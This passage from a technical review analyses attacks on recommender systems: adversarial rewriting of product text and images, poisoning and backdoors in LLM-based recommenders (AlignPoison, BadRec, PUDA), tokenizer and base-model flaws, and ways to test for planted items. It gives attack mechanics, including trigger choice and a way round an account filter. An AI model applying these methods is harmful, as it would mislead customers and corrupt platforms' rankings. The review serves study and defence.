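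The tests on sequential recommenders used Amazon books, with 1 per cent of the catalogue as targets. FDSA, unlike UniSRec here, relies heavily on item IDs. A lower average rank is better for the attacker:

| Description of the target items | UniSRec, average rank | UniSRec, share of top-20 places | FDSA, average rank | FDSA, share of top-20 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 552 | 8.8% | 550 | 9.7% |
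| Rewritten by GPT-4 without examples | 523 | 9.0% | 550 | 10.4% |
| Fine-tuned OPT, white-box | 395 | 18.0% | 515 | 13.0% |
| Fine-tuned OPT, black-box | 457 | 14.7% | 540 | 10.4% |
| Larger model shown examples | 433 | 16.2% | 535 | 10.2% |

On UniSRec, the white-box attack doubled the targets' share of the top 20, and the black-box attack raised it by two thirds. On FDSA, the black-box attack had almost no effect. Simply rewriting the descriptions with GPT-4 also brought little gain, so fluent writing alone does not explain the results.

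These ranks are probably among about 1,100 candidates, not the full catalogue of 10,000 books. With their original descriptions, the roughly 100 targets had an average rank of about 550 and took about 9 per cent of the places in each list, as they would if 1,100 candidates were ranked at random. In the full catalogue, each target would have to overtake about nine times as many competitors, so the table is a better guide to how strongly the text moves the ranking than to how often customers would see the books.

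The black-box attack also requires more access than editing a description. Oh and colleagues allow up to 5,000 fake profiles with 50 queries each, or 250,000 queries in total, and assume that the attacker knows whether the recommender is sequential. They use a UniSRec model as the surrogate for both sequential victims, UniSRec and FDSA. The matching architecture may partly explain why the attack did so much better on UniSRec than on FDSA.

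These experiments left the trained recommender unchanged and replaced only the text of the target items. Overall accuracy hardly changed. In a test with a non-sequential model, the error in predicted ratings was 0.76816 with the attack and 0.76821 without it. A platform that monitors only average accuracy would not notice an attack like this.

### Changing a photograph

Images give the seller more room for invisible changes, because altering thousands of pixels slightly can move the encoder's output a long way while the picture looks the same to a person. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, studied this attack on recommenders that use photographs to rank new products. One of their victims, VBPR, scores an item by

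$$\hat{y}_{ui}=\alpha+\beta_u+\beta_i+\gamma_u^{T}\gamma_i+\theta_u^{T}E\,\Phi(X_i)$$

Here Φ is a pre-trained image encoder, X_i is the product's photograph, and E is a learned matrix that converts the encoder's output into a form comparable with the user's visual preferences θ_u. The terms α and β_u are the same for every item a user might see, so they don't affect the ranking. The terms β_i and γ_i depend on past purchases, which a new product does not have. The last term therefore has a large influence on where a new product ranks, and the seller supplies the photograph that this term uses.

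Liu and Larson consider three attackers. An insider knows the users' vectors and can raise the last term for them directly. This is unrealistic for most sellers, but it shows how much damage is possible. An expert knows only the image encoder and one product that sells well, which the paper calls a hook item. The expert's task amounts to finding a small change δ that brings the two photographs together in the encoder's vector space:

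$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\Phi(X+\delta)-\Phi(X_{\text{hook}})\rVert,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon$$

The third attacker doesn't have the encoder either and relies on general knowledge of which products sell. The expert attacker is the most relevant to shared components, because recommenders often use public encoders and bestsellers are easy to identify.

To test the attacks under realistic competition, Liu and Larson had an ordinary recommender pick items that suited each user, added the new product, and let the image-based recommender rank the whole set. They conclude that neither image compression nor a common form of adversarial training removes the danger. Their three attacks remain a standard comparison, and *C3H* (2026) tests all three on recommenders with CLIP image vectors. Liu and Larson's 2021 study attacked recommenders that do not model the order of purchases, but a sequential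 recommender that scores items by a dot product with a frozen image vector has the same weakness.

*A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* reports successful attacks even where images contributed only modestly to the recommender's accuracy, so a small contribution is not a reason to dismiss the risk. The attacker has no access to the model's parameters and uses its scores to estimate which pixel changes help the attack.

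Changes to an item's image and text can work against each other when an attacker tries to promote the item to many people at once. In *Band Together*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) calculated which users had the most influence on each change. The users who determined the best direction for the image vector were mostly different from those who determined it for the text vector, so the combined item suits neither group as well as it could. Xian and colleagues altered the vectors directly, with full access to the model, so their results don't show that a seller could produce a photograph and description with the same effect.

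### Covers and titles of new videos

Platforms usually compress and resize what people upload, which can destroy small changes to pixels. *Beyond Covers and Titles* studies edits that survive this processing because they are visible. Its attack, REAP, leaves the video itself unchanged but adds a caption or sticker to the cover, changes the cover's colours, crops it and appends three hashtags to the title.

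The attack targets SASRec-style recommenders that use frozen CLIP or SigLIP encoders, plus a hybrid that adds item IDs for videos that already have viewers. For each of 300 new videos, the attacker tries to reach three groups of users whose interests are unrelated to the video, such as gamers for a cooking video. The attacker first tries 120 random combinations of edits, then runs another 80 trials to adjust the position, size and colour of the best one. Each trial simulates the platform's processing several times and measures the effect on 500 users. The final test uses 1,000 other users.

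| | CLIP | SigLIP | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in rank with chosen captions and hashtags, in percentage points of the catalogue | 34.3 | 32.0 | 19.3 |
| Rise with random words instead | 26.3 | 25.7 | 12.2 |
| Users with the video in their top 500, before and after | 1.1% to 17.0% | 1.5% to 15.2% | 1.7% to 7.9% |

A rise of 32 points means that the video overtook about 6,300 of the 19,738 videos in the catalogue, almost a third. Most of that movement happened far down the list, but the share of users with the video in their top 500 also grew about tenfold on SigLIP. A place in the top 500 does not mean that anyone saw the video, but the increase would matter if a second model chose the final recommendations from those 500.

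Random words produced 80 per cent of the rise on SigLIP and 63 per cent on the hybrid. The video also rose for users outside the three target groups, by almost the same amount as it did with random words. The attack therefore works mainly by finding visible text that the recommender overvalues for almost everybody. Gaming-related captions help reach gamers but add only six to eight points.

Invisible pixel changes, by contrast, rarely worked once the simulated video platform had processed the uploads. Before processing, an attack with full access to the model put the videos into the top 500 for 91.5 per cent of the users it targeted on SigLIP. Afterwards, the share was 0.6 per cent. The platform also rescales, crops and re-encodes each upload, which may explain the apparent conflict with Liu and Larson's finding that compression is not enough to stop such attacks. The paper doesn't describe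 optimising the pixel attack to survive those steps, so a more robust version might do better.

REAP's main results assume that creators can see exact scores for hundreds of users, but *Beyond Covers and Titles* acknowledges that they rarely can. The study also treats comments as a sign of viewing and tests the models offline.

### Whether one edit works on several recommenders

A seller who could write one description and rise on every platform with the same encoder would have a much more powerful attack than one who has to start again for each. There is a simple reason to expect this of imitation. UniSRec lets each platform train its own b and W in the transformation (x − b)W. If x′ is the edited item's text vector and p is that of the popular item, the distance between them after the transformation depends only on

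$$(x'-b)W-(p-b)W=(x'-p)W$$

If x′ is very close to p, the two items stay close on any platform unless W stretches the small remaining difference. A similar argument applies to UniSRec, which combines several such transformations. The seller still needs an item like p to be popular on the second platform. A description tuned to one recommender's scores is not guaranteed to carry over to another platform.

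Most of the experiments do not test whether the same edited item works against several recommenders. TextSimu succeeded against four recommenders, but its personas revised the text using feedback from the recommender under attack. Oh and colleagues built a separate surrogate for each victim. Neither study tried one description on more than one recommender. *VENOMREC* (2026), an attack on recommenders that combine images and text, also promoted items on DiffMM, a model with a very different architecture. That would demonstrate transfer only if the same edited items had worked on both models.

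*Beyond Covers and Titles* provides the most direct evidence. The attacker selected an edit on a surrogate, without querying the deployed recommender, and the edit still raised videos by 24.0 points, about three quarters of REAP's usual gain on SigLIP. The paper gives no details of the surrogate, so it is unclear whether the edit also transferred across encoders. Since random captions work almost as well as chosen ones, much of the effect may come from a general tendency, shared by many such recommenders, to rank videos higher when their covers contain text.

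Oh and colleagues offer indirect evidence about whether malicious item descriptions still work when the encoder changes. Their attack computes text vectors with the language model it is training, while the final tests use a different encoder, SBERT. The descriptions therefore had to work with an encoder that wasn't used to create them, but the study doesn't measure how much the change weakened their effect.

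*Visual Inception* (2026) reports that an image attack succeeded 65.7 per cent of the time against an encoder it was not designed for. This figure comes from a single pair of encoders, and the target was a shopping assistant that stores images in its memory, not a sequential recommender. The attack transferred much less well to DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. Encoders like CLIP, which are trained to match images with captions, probably share more weaknesses with each other than with DINOv2.

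Some recommenders use a language model both to encode items and to rank them. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) attacks these recommenders by combining edited descriptions with fake histories.

### Where copywriting ends and manipulation begins

Sellers have long borrowed language from bestsellers, and a clearer description can help customers as well as the recommender. An edit is therefore not manipulative just because the seller wants a higher rank, and a better first test is whether the new text is true.

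TextSimu's worked example fails that test. The original text describes an ordinary lavender soap with aloe vera and vitamin E. The attack imitates a popular French soap that is "quad-milled" for a smooth lather. One persona suggests adding this process, and the final description calls the lavender soap handcrafted and quad-milled, though the original supports neither claim. An honest seller could use the same method but allow only facts about the product. Wang and colleagues did not test how much of the promotion would remain with that restriction, so it is unclear whether the attack depends on false claims.

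The rewritten book descriptions raise a similar problem. Some contain vague praise such as "best romance books", which many people would consider normal advertising. Another invents a plot by treating the book's author as its main character. Oh and colleagues argue that such errors matter less in an attack, because the attacker only wants to promote the item. But the errors still matter to customers, who may buy the wrong book because of them.

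There is limited evidence that people find the attack's descriptions natural, and a description that sounds natural can still be dishonest. Five evaluators each compared 20 sets of three descriptions (the original, one by GPT-2 and one by the attack) and chose the most realistic in each set. They chose the attack's version 32 times and GPT-2's 9 times. If every comparison had one winner, they chose the original the other 59 times. The attack clearly beat GPT-2, a weak model by current standards, but the evaluators still preferred the real descriptions.

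Checking whether an edit is truthful can't always settle the matter, because a random word on a video cover may not claim anything, so it also helps to look at who receives the extra recommendations. A more informative title should mainly help a cooking video reach people who like cooking, whereas REAP raised such videos among gamers and almost everyone else. Honest edits did not help in that study. Ordinary improvements to the picture gained nothing, and when creators repeated their own title on the cover, their videos fell by 8.5 to 10.3 points, depending on the model, among people who had actually commented on them.

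Neither test gives a platform a sharp boundary. A true description can be full of popular keywords chosen only for the encoder, and a good advertisement may interest people who had never considered the product. Detectors such as Wang and colleagues' RewriteDetection look for signs of machine-written text, but those signs are only partial evidence because honest sellers use language models too. The clearest cases are edits that make false claims or raise an item's ranking for people with no interest in what it really is.

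## Poisoning recommenders built on language models

A recommender built on a language model generates its answer token by token instead of scoring every item. Platforms usually start with a public model such as Qwen or Llama and train it further on their customers' histories.

An attacker can poison the data that a platform uses for this training, and starting from a clean base model does not protect against that. A shared part, either the language model or the tokenizer that turns items into codes, could also be flawed from the start, and the flaw would reach every platform that uses that part. The three attacks described here, AlignPoison, BadRec and PUDA, poison the platform's own training data. There is much less evidence about the shared parts.

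### What the model reads and writes

Some of these recommenders, such as TALLRec and SPRec, take a text prompt containing an instruction and the titles of a user's past purchases, then predict the next item or assess a suggested one. A seller can therefore change the model's input by editing an item's title.

Other recommenders represent each item with a semantic ID, which is a short code. *MiniOneRec* (2025), a typical design, derives the code from the item's title and description. The code consists of three numbers, each with 256 possible values. The language model receives only these numbers, so editing a title has no effect unless it changes the code.

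The probability of an item with code s₁, s₂, s₃ after a history H is

$$P(s_1,s_2,s_3\mid H)=P(s_1\mid H)\,P(s_2\mid H,s_1)\,P(s_3\mid H,s_1,s_2)$$

Suppose the camping lantern has the code 12-40-7, and the model gives these numbers probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.8. The lantern's probability is then 0.004, and the beam search will probably drop it at the second number. If poisoned data raise the second probability to 0.4, the lantern's probability becomes 0.16, which would put it near the top of the list. A fake history that ends with the lantern trains the model to predict these three numbers, because the usual loss rewards the model for predicting each number in the next item's code.

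### How AlignPoison links an obscure item to a bestseller

Zhang and colleagues designed AlignPoison for recommenders that generate codes. The attacker wants the recommender to suggest an unpopular item, the target, to customers who have just bought a particular bestseller, the trigger. Each fake history consists of a short context, then the trigger, then the target. To promote a lantern to buyers of a popular stove, a fake account might buy a tent, a sleeping bag, the stove and then the lantern.

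The attacker can add a small share of fake histories, view the catalogue and ask the recommender for its top recommendations after any history. The attacker can't see the model's parameters, the tokenizer, real histories or overall sales figures, and can't edit item descriptions. Assuming that the attacker can query with any history is generous, since on most shopping sites they would first have to build up each history with an account.

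AlignPoison looks for contexts that many real buyers of the trigger share. The share of histories that contain context Q followed by trigger I is

$$\mu(Q,I)=\nu(Q)\,p(I\mid Q)$$

where ν(Q) is how often the context occurs and p(I | Q) is how often the trigger follows it. If 3 per cent of histories contain the tent and the sleeping bag, and a fifth of those continue with the stove, the whole pattern occurs in 0.6 per cent of histories. A context that occurs in 4 per cent but leads to the stove only one time in a hundred gives 0.04 per cent. The second context is more common, yet far fewer stove buyers have it in their histories.

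The attacker can't observe either factor and estimates both from the recommender's answers. If the stove ranks high when the attacker submits the context, the model already expects people with that context to buy it. If the items in the context often appear in other recommendation lists, they are probably popular. The attacker combines the two estimates in a score,

$$U(Q)=\phi(r(Q))^{w_r}\cdot \mathrm{pop}(Q)^{w_p}$$

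where r is the trigger's rank, φ falls as the rank gets worse, pop is the average exposure of the items in the context (a geometric mean), and the exponents set the weight of each part. AlignPoison discards contexts for which the trigger does not appear in the list at all. It then draws from the rest with probabilities proportional to exp(U/α), so better contexts come up more often. A small α concentrates the fake histories on a few contexts, and a large one spreads them out.

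The formula for μ accounts for which contexts real customers are likely to share, but not for how quickly the model learns from them, so Zhang and colleagues had to test whether the score picks good contexts. On office products, with fake histories making up 0.5 per cent of the data, contexts chosen by both popularity and the trigger's rank raised the target's HIT@3 by 16.6 percentage points. Rank alone raised it by 11.2 points, popularity alone by 4.8, and random choice by 10.0. Popular contexts were therefore worse than random ones unless they also led to the trigger.

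Random contexts may do well because they share only the trigger and the target, so the model learns to react to the trigger whatever came before it. If the same few popular contexts recur, the model can link the target to those contexts instead. This would explain why the attack was weaker at α = 0.1, where it used nearly the same contexts every time, than at α = 0.5.

### How much the trigger does by itself

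The test recommender follows the *MiniOneRec* design, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the language model. The datasets are Amazon industrial and scientific supplies ("Industrial"), Amazon office products, and MicroLens, a collection of short videos. Each target is from the least popular fifth of its catalogue and has its own trigger from the 20 most popular items.

Zhang and colleagues measure success as the rise in the target's HIT@N over a clean model, counting only histories that end with the trigger. The table gives this rise for HIT@10, in percentage points. In every row except the first, the fake histories end with the trigger and the target, so those rows differ only in the context.

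| Fake histories | Industrial, 0.5% | Industrial, 1% | Office, 0.5% | Office, 1% | MicroLens, 0.5% | MicroLens, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random context, no trigger | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Random context | 19.9 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.5 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Popular items | 22.7 | 24.0 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Items often seen with the target | 16.0 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
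| Context adapted from DDSP | 20.5 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| AlignPoison | 36.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 23.2 | 23.0 |

At 0.5 per cent poison on Industrial, AlignPoison raised HIT@10 by 36.7 points, against 22.7 for the best alternative. Much of this gain comes from the trigger. With random contexts at 1 per cent, HIT@10 rose by 43.3 points with the trigger and 0.1 without it. Choosing the context carefully helped most at the lower budget and on MicroLens. On office products at 1 per cent, it added only 0.4 points to HIT@10, and random contexts did better on HIT@5, by 31.5 to 29.6.

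The trigger is so effective because it makes the few fake interactions with a target follow the same item. On MicroLens, 0.5 per cent of the training data is about 190 fake histories if the percentage refers to training examples, or nine or ten per target when spread over 20 pairs. Each trigger appears 300 to 500 times in the clean data, and what people watch next varies widely, so a video that follows the trigger ten times may already be one of its most frequent successors. Without the trigger, those ten appearances would follow ten unrelated items and have almost no effect on the model.

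When the target did appear, it was often near the top. At 1 per cent poison, the rise in HIT@3 was 81 per cent of the rise in HIT@50 on Industrial, 87 per cent on MicroLens and 65 per cent on office products. In one Industrial example, a customer bought cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and a digital caliper, which was the trigger. The clean model did not list the target, a metal hose clamp, in its top 50, but the poisoned model put it first. The clean model's first choice, a humidity monitor, moved down only one place.

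These figures don't measure the target's exposure among all users. A MicroLens trigger accounts for roughly 1 per cent of all views, so a rise of 23 points after the trigger adds the target to only 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of all lists. The fake-user attacks on SASRec achieved more for a single item, but this attack used its budget to promote about 20 items at once. Every test history also stops at the trigger, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts once the customer buys something else.

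Zhang and colleagues present AlignPoison as a conditional attack but do not report how often the target appeared after histories without the trigger. They acknowledge that their measure does not show that the increase is limited to triggered histories. They also checked ordinary accuracy on histories that do not end with a trigger. HIT@10 stayed roughly the same on both Amazon datasets but fell from 0.06 to 0.04 on MicroLens at 0.5 per cent poison. They call this drop minor, though it is about a third.

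Small differences between the attacks are also uncertain. The paper lists one random seed and no margins of error, and some attacks became weaker when the poison doubled. With 1 per cent poison on the Industrial dataset, two of the alternatives have identical results at all five list lengths, which looks like a copying error. The trigger's effect is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but the 0.4-point difference on office products is not.

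Limiting an attacker's queries would not help much. With a query budget of 20 on MicroLens, AlignPoison still raised HIT@10 by 18.4 points, and with 100 it nearly matched the full attack. An attacker who uses random contexts with a trigger needs no queries.

### What the Llama test shows about transfer

Zhang and colleagues repeated the MicroLens test at 0.5 per cent with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in place of Qwen. AlignPoison raised HIT@10 by 18.7 points, compared with 23.2 on Qwen, while random contexts with the trigger raised it by 13.6, compared with 11.3. AlignPoison's advantage was therefore 5.1 points on Llama, down from 11.9 on Qwen.

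The test shows that the method works on a second language model, but not that fake histories designed for one recommender work on another. AlignPoison chooses its contexts by querying the recommender under attack, and the paper does not describe reusing the Qwen contexts on Llama. The random contexts are better evidence of what an attacker who knows nothing about the model could do, because they do not depend on either recommender's answers and worked on both.

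The test also does not show that a recommender can inherit the attack from a pre-trained model. In both cases the platform starts with an ordinary public model and trains it on poisoned histories, so a second platform that downloads the same Qwen or Llama model gets none of the poison. The attack could carry over only if the second platform used the first platform's adapted model and the same item codes.

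### Whether a platform could detect the fake accounts

The paper tests two detectors. Fraudulent Action Propagation (FAP), a method from 2015, starts with a few suspicious accounts and spreads suspicion to others through the items they share. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of real users, it caught between 0.0 and 1.2 per cent of the fake ones. Picking accounts at random would catch about 1 per cent, so FAP did no better than chance.

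This may partly reflect how the test used FAP. The test started FAP from five accounts selected for their activity, profile size and the rarity of their items. If they belonged to real customers, FAP spread suspicion from the wrong accounts.

The second detector measures how far the model's internal vector for a history lies from those of ordinary histories. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random fake history as more suspicious than a random real one, was 0.67 on office products, 0.64 on Industrial and 0.71 on MicroLens. This is better than chance (0.5), but not good enough to identify individual accounts reliably. For fake histories with popular items as context, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.94. The detector examined only the context and the trigger, not the unusual step from a bestseller to an item that hardly anyone buys.

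The fake accounts may also be easier to find than these results suggest. Zhang and colleagues kept only Amazon users with at least five interactions, then added fake histories made up of the trigger, the target and at most two context items. If each history belongs to its own account, running the same filter again would remove them all. An attacker could easily get around this by adding a third context item, which brings each history to five interactions. On MicroLens, three context items worked slightly better than two.

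### A trigger in the item's title

In AlignPoison, the trigger is something the customer bought. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, by Ning, Fan and Li, presents BadRec, an attack that puts the trigger in the title of the item the attacker wants to sell. The attacker adds text to the titles of some items and has fake users interact with those items. When the platform trains on these data, the language model learns to treat the added text as a sign that a customer will want the item.

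In the April 2025 preprint, poisoning 1 per cent of the training data was enough to plant the backdoor in two recommenders, TALLRec and LLaRA, with success rates close to 100 per cent. The work appeared in a journal in 2026, and its second half proposes a defence.

A text trigger has an advantage over a popular item. Real customers buy many different things after a bestseller, and each of those purchases weakens the link between the bestseller and the target. If the trigger text never appears in the titles of legitimate items, no real purchase weakens the link the model learned from the fake users. The attacker might also be able to reuse the trigger on new items without creating more fake accounts for each one.

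The success rate is not comparable with AlignPoison's figures. In their original designs, TALLRec outputs yes or no for one suggested item, and LLaRA chooses from a short list of candidates. Promoting an item is much easier in these settings than when it must outrank a whole catalogue. On a real platform, another part of the system would first have to put the item on that short list.

The attacker also needs fake accounts and control over item titles, so the most likely attacker is a seller. In a recommender that uses semantic IDs, the trigger text would not reach the language model directly. It could affect the model only through the item's semantic ID, which may not change when a few words are added.

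### An attack without knowledge of the prompt

When a recommender represents user histories as text, its behaviour depends partly on the platform's instruction to the model, which outsiders can't normally see. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* introduces PUDA, an attack that first tries to reconstruct this instruction. The attacker gives GPT-4o real histories with the items that followed and asks what instruction could have produced them. The attack keeps the candidate instructions that work best on a surrogate model, combines and varies them, and repeats this until the best one stops improving.

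The attacker trains the surrogate on the observed histories and on altered copies of them, using the platform's recommender to label the copies. The attacker then uses the surrogate to design two kinds of poison.

- A language model rewrites the target's title in the style of popular items and of items that the surrogate recommends often even though few people buy them. Similarity limits are meant to keep the title close to the original.
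- Fake accounts start with a popular item. At each further step, the attack considers the surrogate's recommendations, the target items and the most popular items, then adds whichever makes the history most similar to an average real one.

The second rule doesn't match the stated aim of giving fake users a strong preference for the target. It rewards only similarity to real histories, so the target gets into a fake history only when its title happens to fit.

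In the experiments, the platform's recommender was SPRec with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The surrogate used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and had access to 20 per cent of the real interactions. The targets were five of the least popular items, and the number of fake accounts was 2 per cent of the number of real users. Hit rates are in per cent. The last column shows what each item's HIT@50 would be if all items appeared equally often.

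| Dataset | Fake accounts | HIT@10, clean | HIT@10, PUDA | HIT@50, clean | HIT@50, PUDA | HIT@50, average item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 805 | 0.0105 | 0.0405 | 0.0317 | 0.0927 | 0.092 |
| Goodreads books | 121 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0657 | 1.23 |
| Steam games | 598 | 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0843 | 0.1635 | 0.156 |

The paper emphasises that exposure on beauty products nearly quadrupled, but with 805 fake accounts, the number of users with a target in their top ten rose from about 4 to about 16. At top 50, PUDA gave the least popular beauty products and games about as much exposure as an average item, while the least popular books got far less. Inserting punctuation into the book titles gave the same HIT@50 as PUDA without any fake accounts. The figures are not entirely reliable, since NDCG@10 on beauty products is slightly higher than HIT@10, which should be impossible.

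PUDA tests transfer from a surrogate by applying the same poison to the smaller model and then the larger one. The paper doesn't report how well the poison worked on the surrogate, so the loss in transfer is unknown. Both models belong to the same family, so the experiment doesn't show how well the poison would work if the platform used a model from another family, such as Qwen.

The similarity limits are also not strictly enforced. For beauty products, the original and new titles should share at least 70 per cent of their combined vocabulary. In the paper's example, "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" becomes a title that adds "Long-Wearing" and a size, and the two versions share only about 45 per cent. This may be because PUDA accepts its best attempt when it runs out of tries. The new title would mislead customers if the pencil were not long-wearing.

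### Flaws in a shared tokenizer

A tokenizer can favour an item even if nobody has tampered with the tokenizer. It may give two items with similar descriptions the same code, although customers may treat them quite differently, as *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation* (2026) points out. The generator cannot tell items with the same code apart and, as *Gryphon* (2026) notes, gives them all the same score.

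A seller could try to exploit this by writing a description that gives an obscure product the same code as a bestseller. On a platform that allows shared codes, the two products would tie for every customer, and the platform would need another rule to choose which to show.

Many platforms would avoid the tie by adding an extra number to each code. This weakens the effect but doesn't necessarily remove it. If the model gives the shared code a probability of 0.2, and the extra number splits it 95 to 5 in favour of the bestseller, the obscure product still gets 0.01, which is 40 times the average in a catalogue of 4,000 items. A platform could instead move one of the two products to an unused code.

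The RQ-VAE picks the nearest entry in each codebook, so small edits to a description would often leave the code unchanged. The code changes abruptly when the vector crosses a boundary between entries. Attacks on text classifiers also work by pushing a text across a boundary, so the word swaps that failed against UniSRec might work better against a tokenizer.

All of this is inferred from the design. No test of an attack on an item tokenizer seems to have been published by October 2026, and Zhang and colleagues kept their tokenizer fixed. If the encoder and codebook are public, a seller could compute the code for every draft in advance.

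A dishonest provider could build codebooks that give chosen items the same first numbers as bestsellers. But if the platform trains its own language model on these codes, the model still learns from real purchases which items follow which. The provider would have much more influence if it released both the tokenizer and the trained recommender.

### Flaws in the base language model

General language models can carry backdoors too. *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark for models that generate text, covers poisoned training data, altered weights and other methods in more than 200 experiments on six model architectures. Its results show that a provider could release a language model with hidden behaviour, but not that the behaviour would still promote an item after a platform turned the model into a recommender. AlignPoison, BadRec and PUDA don't test this either, because each introduces its poison after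 the base model's release.

The risk probably depends on how the recommender represents items. If it reads titles, a backdoor triggered by a certain phrase could remain usable, since a seller can put the phrase in a title. Platforms also often adapt such models with LoRA, as in the PUDA experiments, which leaves the original weights unchanged. If the recommender uses semantic IDs instead, the provider of the base model usually can't know which code the platform will later give to an item, so planting a preference for that item in advance would be hard.

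A provider that releases a complete generative recommender, including the item codes, does not have this problem and could try the same kind of backdoor that Wu and colleagues planted in SASRec. Clean fine-tuning might correct it more reliably than it did there. With BPR, few clean examples lower the target's score directly, whereas a language model's usual loss compares all possible tokens at every step. The gradient of this loss with respect to the score of token k is

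$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbb{1}[k\text{ is correct}]$$

where p_k is the token's probability. Whenever the target's token is wrong, a clean example pushes its score down, and the push is stronger the more probable the backdoor has made it. This works only on histories that activate the backdoor, because elsewhere the target's token already has a low probability. A platform whose own data rarely contain the trigger would have few chances to correct the model.

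## Testing a pre-trained model before adopting it

A platform can't inspect the provider's training data, but it can run the released model on its own customers' histories as often as it likes and count which items the model recommends. A careful test has five steps:

1. Train a reference model on the platform's own data.
2. Compare how often each item appears in the two models' recommendations.
3. Repeat the comparison for separate groups of users.
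4. Vary the histories, profiles and item texts in ways that might activate a backdoor.
5. Fine-tune or prompt-tune the model as planned and run the same tests again.

An independent tester without customer data can simulate users. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) starts each simulated user with either a real history from an existing dataset or a single random item. Real histories are more realistic, but random items also cover rare situations, such as a new customer who has bought one obscure product.

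### Training a reference model

The reference model shows roughly what customers would see without the provider's influence. But the platforms that most need a pre-trained model have the least data for checking one. In Wu and colleagues' AliEC test, the platform had 30,000 clicks, so at least 79,000 of its 109,000 items had none, and a model trained on these data would contain almost no information about those items.

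Models that have not been tampered with can also rank items differently from each other. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) reports that when models were trained twice from different random starting values, their accuracy almost always differed by less than 1 per cent, but their rankings differed considerably. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022) found that a minimal change to the training data can alter every user's top ten recommendations while leaving overall accuracy the same.

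The tester should therefore train several reference models and ignore any difference between them and the pre-trained model that is no larger than the differences among the reference models. This allows for chance, but not for real differences in taste between the provider's customers and the platform's. A pre-trained model from an unrelated provider would make a fairer comparison, if one exists for the same catalogue. The comparison also fails if a seller has planted fake accounts in the platform's own data, because the reference models then favour the same item.

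### Comparing the exposure of each item

Wu and colleagues propose a detector for this step. For every item i, it measures HIT@N under the pre-trained model (P) and the local model (L), and subtracts one from the other at four list lengths:

$$d_i=\bigl(\text{HIT@}N_i^{P}-\text{HIT@}N_i^{L}\bigr)_{N=5,\,10,\,50,\,100}$$

Each item now has four numbers. K-means, a standard clustering method, places two centres among the items, assigns each item to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. One cluster, presumably the smaller, contains the suspect items, though the paper doesn't specify which.

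Wu and colleagues report recall, the share of planted items that the detector found, and precision, the share of flagged items that were really planted. With 300 planted items, a recall of 0.40 means that the detector found 120. A precision of 0.563 means that these 120 were among 120/0.563, or about 213, flagged items, so 93 flags were false alarms. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Attack | Recall | Precision | Targets found | Items flagged |
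|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIKM, replacement, all users | 0.400 | 0.563 | 120 | 213 |
| CIKM, replacement, men | 0.100 | 0.260 | 30 | 115 |
| CIKM, prompt attack, men | 0.040 | 0.120 | 12 | 100 |
| AliEC, replacement, all users | 0.157 | 0.318 | 47 | 148 |
| AliEC, replacement, aged 20 to 30 | 0.017 | 0.035 | 5 | 146 |
| AliEC, prompt attack, aged 20 to 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unknown |

The fifth row corrects a probable printing error. The paper gives a recall of 0.035, a precision of 0.023 and an F1 score of 0.017. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can't be lower than both. The numbers are consistent if 0.023 is the F1 score, 0.017 the recall and 0.035 the precision.

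The detector does much better than chance on CIKM. In the prompt attack, 12 of the 100 items it flagged were planted, whereas a random 100 items from the catalogue would include a planted one only about a quarter of the time. A tester who noticed that those 12 came from the same seller would have a good lead. But the detector missed the other 288 planted items, and it found none on AliEC.

The tester also can't use K-means to determine whether an attack took place, because it produces two clusters even when the model is clean. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem in using K-means to separate poisoned training examples from clean ones. It adds a check on the clusters' sizes, since clean examples split into roughly equal halves and poisoned ones formed a small cluster. That check would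 probably fail here, because exposure is very uneven even in a clean recommender, and K-means may separate a few bestsellers from everything else.

Wu and colleagues don't report how many items the detector flags when the pre-trained model is clean. Their published instructions don't include a command for running the detector either, so anyone who wants to measure its false alarms has to rebuild it from a short description.

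### How popular items hide planted ones

K-means flags the items with the largest differences between the two models, and popular items can differ more than an attacked one. Suppose the share of users with a tent in their top ten is 5 percentage points higher under the pre-trained model than under the local model, and the share with a stove is 4 points higher, because the provider's customers camp more often. The planted lantern gains 1.6 points, and thousands of other items gain nothing. Grouping the lantern with those thousands adds about 2.6 (1.6²) to the sum of squared distances that K-means is designed to minimise, while grouping it with the tent and stove adds about 5.6. The algorithm therefore flags the tent and stove and classifies the lantern as normal.

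The choice of list lengths may make this worse. An item that enters the top five for 1 per cent of users gains one point in all four measures, which puts it at a distance of √(1+1+1+1), or 2, from an item that hasn't changed. An item that rises to 90th place for 3 per cent of users gains three points only at N = 100, but its distance is 3, so it looks more suspicious although hardly anyone will see it. Dividing each difference by N would reverse the order, but the paper doesn't mention any such scaling.

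Natural differences between the reference and pre-trained models also help explain why the detector did worse on AliEC, where the replacement attack on all users gave the targets more exposure than on CIKM. AliEC has so few clicks that its reference model can differ from any good pre-trained model on a very large number of items.

### Repeating the comparison by user group

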